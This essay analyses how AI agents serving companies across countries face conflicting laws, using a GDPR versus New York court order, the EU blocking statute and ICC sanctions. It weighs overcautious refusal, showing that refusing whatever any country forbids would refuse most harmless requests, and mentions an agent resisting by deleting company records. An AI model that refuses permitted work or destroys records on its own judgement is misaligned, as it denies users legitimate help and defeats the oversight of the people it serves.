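If the applicable laws only prohibit things, doing nothing complies with all of them. A true conflict can therefore arise only when at least one law requires somebody to act, for example through a court order, a reporting duty or a duty to keep records.

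An amendment can create or remove a conflict between two countries' laws. German businesses must keep accounting vouchers for at least eight years. If another country required the same company to destroy them within nine years, the company could comply with both laws by destroying them in the ninth year. Before the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act shortened the German period from ten years to eight, no date would have satisfied both. Neither law is stricter, since one sets a minimum and the other a maximum.

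### The cost of the strictest rule

A company that operates in many countries cannot always comply by applying the strictest rule it finds anywhere to all its users, because sometimes no single behavior satisfies every country's law. Even when one does, this policy imposes each country's restrictions on users everywhere else. Its advantage is that the company needs only one version of its agent and doesn't have to find out where its users are.

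Thailand punishes insulting its king with three to fifteen years in prison. An agent that followed this rule worldwide would refuse to help a Norwegian newspaper with a cartoon mocking him, even though the cartoon is legal in Norway. The democratic argument for law-following AI does not support that refusal, because Norwegians have no vote in Thailand.

If an agent refuses whatever any country prohibits, the share of harmless requests it refuses grows quickly with the number of countries it counts. Suppose each of 190 countries prohibits a given harmless act with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that no country prohibits it is 0.99^190, or about 15%, so the agent would refuse most harmless requests. The real share would be smaller because countries' laws resemble one another. If the agent counts only the three countries with a real link to the case, the chance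 that none prohibits the act is 97%. Most of the unnecessary refusals therefore come from including countries whose law doesn't apply, so the tests for applicable law matter even to a cautious company.

### An American court order for German emails

Suppose a former business partner sues the New York landlord in New York. The court orders the Berlin company that runs the landlord's agent to hand over all emails from the German tenants within 14 days. The company does enough business in New York for the court to have power over it. The agent that reads the company's post opens the order.

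Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European courts and authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. A company may still be able to comply without such an agreement, because the article leaves other grounds for a transfer open. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that the foreign order does not itself justify handing over the data. Under their two-step test, the company needs a legal basis for processing the data and, separately, a ground for sending them abroad.

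| Legal basis | The EDPB's view when a foreign authority demands the data |
|---|---|
| Consent | Usually inappropriate where an authority is using its powers |
| Contract | Not available |
| Legal obligation | Available if an international agreement makes the order binding |
| Vital interests | Possible in specific cases, such as a search for an abducted child |
| Public interest | Possible where an agreement permits cooperation and EU or national law provides for it |
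| Legitimate interests | Possible in exceptional cases, after weighing them against the tenants' rights |

Only the last row has much chance of covering the emails. The company has an interest in avoiding punishment in New York, but in earlier advice on American law enforcement requests, the EDPB concluded that such an interest did not outweigh the rights of the people concerned. On the second step, the GDPR has an exception for transfers necessary for legal claims, but regulators read it narrowly, as mainly covering occasional transfers.

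An order for every email from every tenant would probably fail this test. Three relevant emails with the names removed might pass. Whether the two laws truly conflict therefore depends on whether the court will accept less than its order asks for, and the agent can't find that out by reading either law.

American courts weigh interests to decide how far to insist on a demand that conflicts with foreign law. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), two French aircraft makers argued that a French criminal statute prevented them from producing documents for a lawsuit in Iowa. The Supreme Court held that an American court can still order production despite such a statute. That court should consider how important and how specific the request is, where the information comes from, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country's interests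 are. The company can also propose using the Hague Evidence Convention, to which Germany and the United States both belong. A German authority would then handle the request, but the Supreme Court held in the same case that American courts need not use the Convention first.

If the court neither narrows the order nor uses the treaty, the company has to choose which penalty to risk. In 1984 an American appeals court upheld a fine of $1,825,000, or $25,000 a day, against the Bank of Nova Scotia for withholding records that Caribbean secrecy laws protected. A company that obeys the order and breaches the GDPR can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

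The Berlin company may not be free to make this choice alone. If it handles the emails only on the landlord's behalf, it is a processor under the GDPR, so it must tell the landlord about the request without undue delay and should follow the landlord's instructions on it. The landlord is also a party to the lawsuit and may want the emails to stay in Germany for reasons unrelated to the tenants' privacy.

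### A law against obeying another law

In 1996 the EU adopted a regulation, known as the blocking statute, that prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. The sanctions covered trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, even by companies with no link to the United States. The statute's annex lists the foreign laws that companies must not obey. European authorities must not recognise foreign judgments that enforce those laws, according to Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022).

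The leading case began in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on a list of Iranian companies that included Bank Melli Iran. Telekom, a German company, cancelled all its contracts with the bank's German branch. It gave no reasons and had no permission from the European Commission. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the statute. The ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), settled three points:

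- The ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. If it appears to have done so to comply with the sanctions, it has to prove that it didn't.
- A court may annul the cancellation, but not if this would cause the company disproportionate loss. The court should weigh the statute's aims against the likely loss, and may take into account that the company never asked the Commission for an exemption.

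Under this ruling, the same cancellation can be legal or illegal depending on the company's reason for it. People's motives are hard to prove, but an AI agent may have written instructions and a log. A line in the system prompt such as "refuse customers on the US sanctions list" would be strong evidence against a European company. A filter that an American developer supplied with the list built in might be too, because the ban applies even without an American order. Deleting the log would not help, because the company would then have no evidence of an innocent reason.

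Licences can turn a true conflict into an apparent one. If the Commission exempts a company because obeying the EU statute would seriously harm it, EU law allows the company to comply with the American law. An American licence to keep trading lets the company obey the EU statute without breaking American law.

Such conflicts can also arise on a known date. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court in The Hague on its sanctions list (Reboul, *The Clock Is Ticking*, 2026). The sanctions bar American companies from serving the court and will probably deter European ones too, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Temporary licences still allow certain transactions, but one licence expires on 7 April 2027. Anadolu Ajansı reported in *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*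 that on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the EU would use the blocking statute.

Suppose a Dutch caterer uses an AI agent to renew its contracts. The blocking statute does not yet cover these sanctions, so it doesn't stop the caterer from dropping the court as a customer to please Washington. That will become illegal if the Commission adds the sanctions to the statute's annex. The Commission can do this without a positive vote in the Council or the Parliament (Duval, 2026, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*), so there may be little warning. Duval expects the statute to work better here than it did for Iran, because a caterer has far less to lose in the United States than an international bank. The agent's rule file needs one entry for the American licence and another for the European annex, and somebody has to watch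 both for changes.

### Ranking the laws

Law has rules for settling conflicts between rules, which Kolt and colleagues count among its advantages over companies' own principles. These rules work within one legal order. Federal law overrides state law in the United States, and EU law takes precedence over German law, so an agent that finds a German statute at odds with an EU regulation can follow the regulation. But neither US nor EU law ranks above the other, and each side's courts apply their own law. Hernandez Delgado makes a related objection to law-following AI, arguing that treating the law as a stable stand-in for a society's values ignores conflicting legal regimes.

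A written constraint can supply the missing ranking of laws. "Where EU and US law conflict, follow EU law" is short, and a company can test it, explain it to regulators and apply it consistently. But somebody has to choose the order, and nobody in a position to do so has authority over both sides. A Californian developer that put American law first would be imposing it on Europeans, and a deployer would choose the order that carried the smaller penalty. Under the blocking statute, writing "US law first" into an agent that serves a European company could be evidence of a breach.

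Reason-based training suits part of the problem. The American factors for foreign documents, the GDPR's legitimate interests test and the EU court's test of disproportionate loss all require weighing, which a fixed ranking can't do. A model that understands that the New York court needs reliable evidence and that the GDPR protects the tenants might propose handing over three redacted emails, an option that both laws allow and a cruder agent would have missed. If no action satisfies both laws, the model's judgement that the American interest is weightier binds neither country. Raz argues that a legitimate authority's rules replace the reasons behind them, but that doesn't help either, because two authorities have weighed the reasons and reached opposite results.

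An agent that looks up the law will find both laws but no rule for choosing between them. That is still better than finding only one, because an agent that searches only German law will refuse the New York order without noticing the penalty of $25,000 a day, and one that searches only American law will send the emails without noticing the German law. A good search should also turn up the procedures for such cases, including the two-step test, the Commission's exemption and the expiry date of a licence. Searching can't help with the remaining cases. Predicting how a court would rule can't help either, because the agent would first have to decide which court to predict.

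### Refusing and asking a person

When no lawful action is left, the agent can decline to choose and pass the matter to a person. A lawyer can ask the New York court to narrow its order, and the company can apply to the Commission for an exemption, neither of which the agent can do. The EDPB suggests that a company unsure whether a treaty applies should consult national authorities such as the justice ministry. The person also answers for the choice, and the company pays the fine. Kolt and colleagues note that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes obliges them to seek clarification from the principal.

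Waiting is also usually easier to reverse than acting. Once the other side's lawyers have read the tenants' emails, nobody can recall them, but a company that waits can still hand them over next week. As with weakened precedents, thousands of copies of one model would tend to decide these conflicts alike, so the developer would in effect be setting international policy.

The person may decide to break one of the laws, and the agent then needs to know whether it may help. A strict law-following agent would have to avoid both making the transfer and refusing to make it, which is impossible. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risks, which could include this one. A reasonable rule for true conflicts would let the agent carry out the choice of an authorised person who has taken legal advice, and require it to record who decided and why. The case for such a rule is much weaker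 where one of the laws protects people from violence or other serious harm.

Referral works only while waiting is legal. The Berlin company has 14 days, so a message from the agent that would be useful on the first day is nearly worthless by the thirteenth. Other deadlines are shorter. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours, including weekends, to report a serious data leak to its regulator. An agent that refers a conflict should therefore state when waiting will break the law and what will happen if nobody answers.

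With the blocking statute, waiting for advice can be a breach from the start. Suppose the annex covers an American sanctions law and an agent is waiting for advice about a listed customer. If it freezes payments in the meantime, it complies with the American law and breaks the European one. If it keeps paying, it does the reverse. A person therefore has to choose the interim action before the first case arrives. The caterer, for example, could continue existing deliveries and sign no new contracts until a lawyer replies. The company should also record its reasons for that instruction.

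Volume also limits how much an agent can refer to lawyers. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day and refers 0.5% of them sends its lawyers 50 cases. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day, enough for two full-time lawyers. A company can reduce the load by deciding each type of conflict once and applying the decision to later cases. Together, these decisions form a priority order, but a narrower one that is based on actual cases and has a named author.

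### Laws that do not deserve obedience

In the conflicts discussed so far, both governments had a fair claim to make their laws. But an authoritarian state might order a messaging company to name the organisers of a protest when the law of the users' own country forbids it. An agent that treats the two laws as equal gives the persecuting state's order as much weight as a law passed by the protesters' own parliament. A company that applied the strictest rule everywhere would enforce that state's censorship in every other country. This is also an objection to law-following AI in general, because a monstrous law can still be legally valid.

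Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. They think a well-aligned AI system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. They worry that an AI system that chooses which laws to obey would undermine the equal application of law and, in time, the rule of law. One response they discuss is to align AI systems with international human rights law, including where domestic law violates it.

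This reply is strongest when the two laws truly conflict, because the agent can't obey both and can use human rights to decide between them without claiming a general power to disobey. Refusing also needs a much weaker justification than resisting, for example by deleting the company's records so that nobody else can compile the list of organisers. An agent that only declines to compile the list leaves the decision with people, who can still overrule it by doing the work themselves.

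Human rights treaties are less neutral than they look, however. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it, so the Chinese government could fairly say it isn't bound. The treaties also let states restrict many rights for reasons like public order, and governments that jail protesters routinely cite that exception. Somebody has to judge whether the exception really applies, and a model trained mostly on English-language text may judge this as an American would.

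Human rights don't settle ordinary conflicts either. In the New York lawsuit, the tenants have a right to privacy and the landlord's opponent has a right to a fair trial, which may depend on the emails. In the dispute over Bank Melli's telephone contracts, no human right obviously outranks the others. In such conflicts, the agent still has to narrow the request, look for a licence and ask a person before the deadline.
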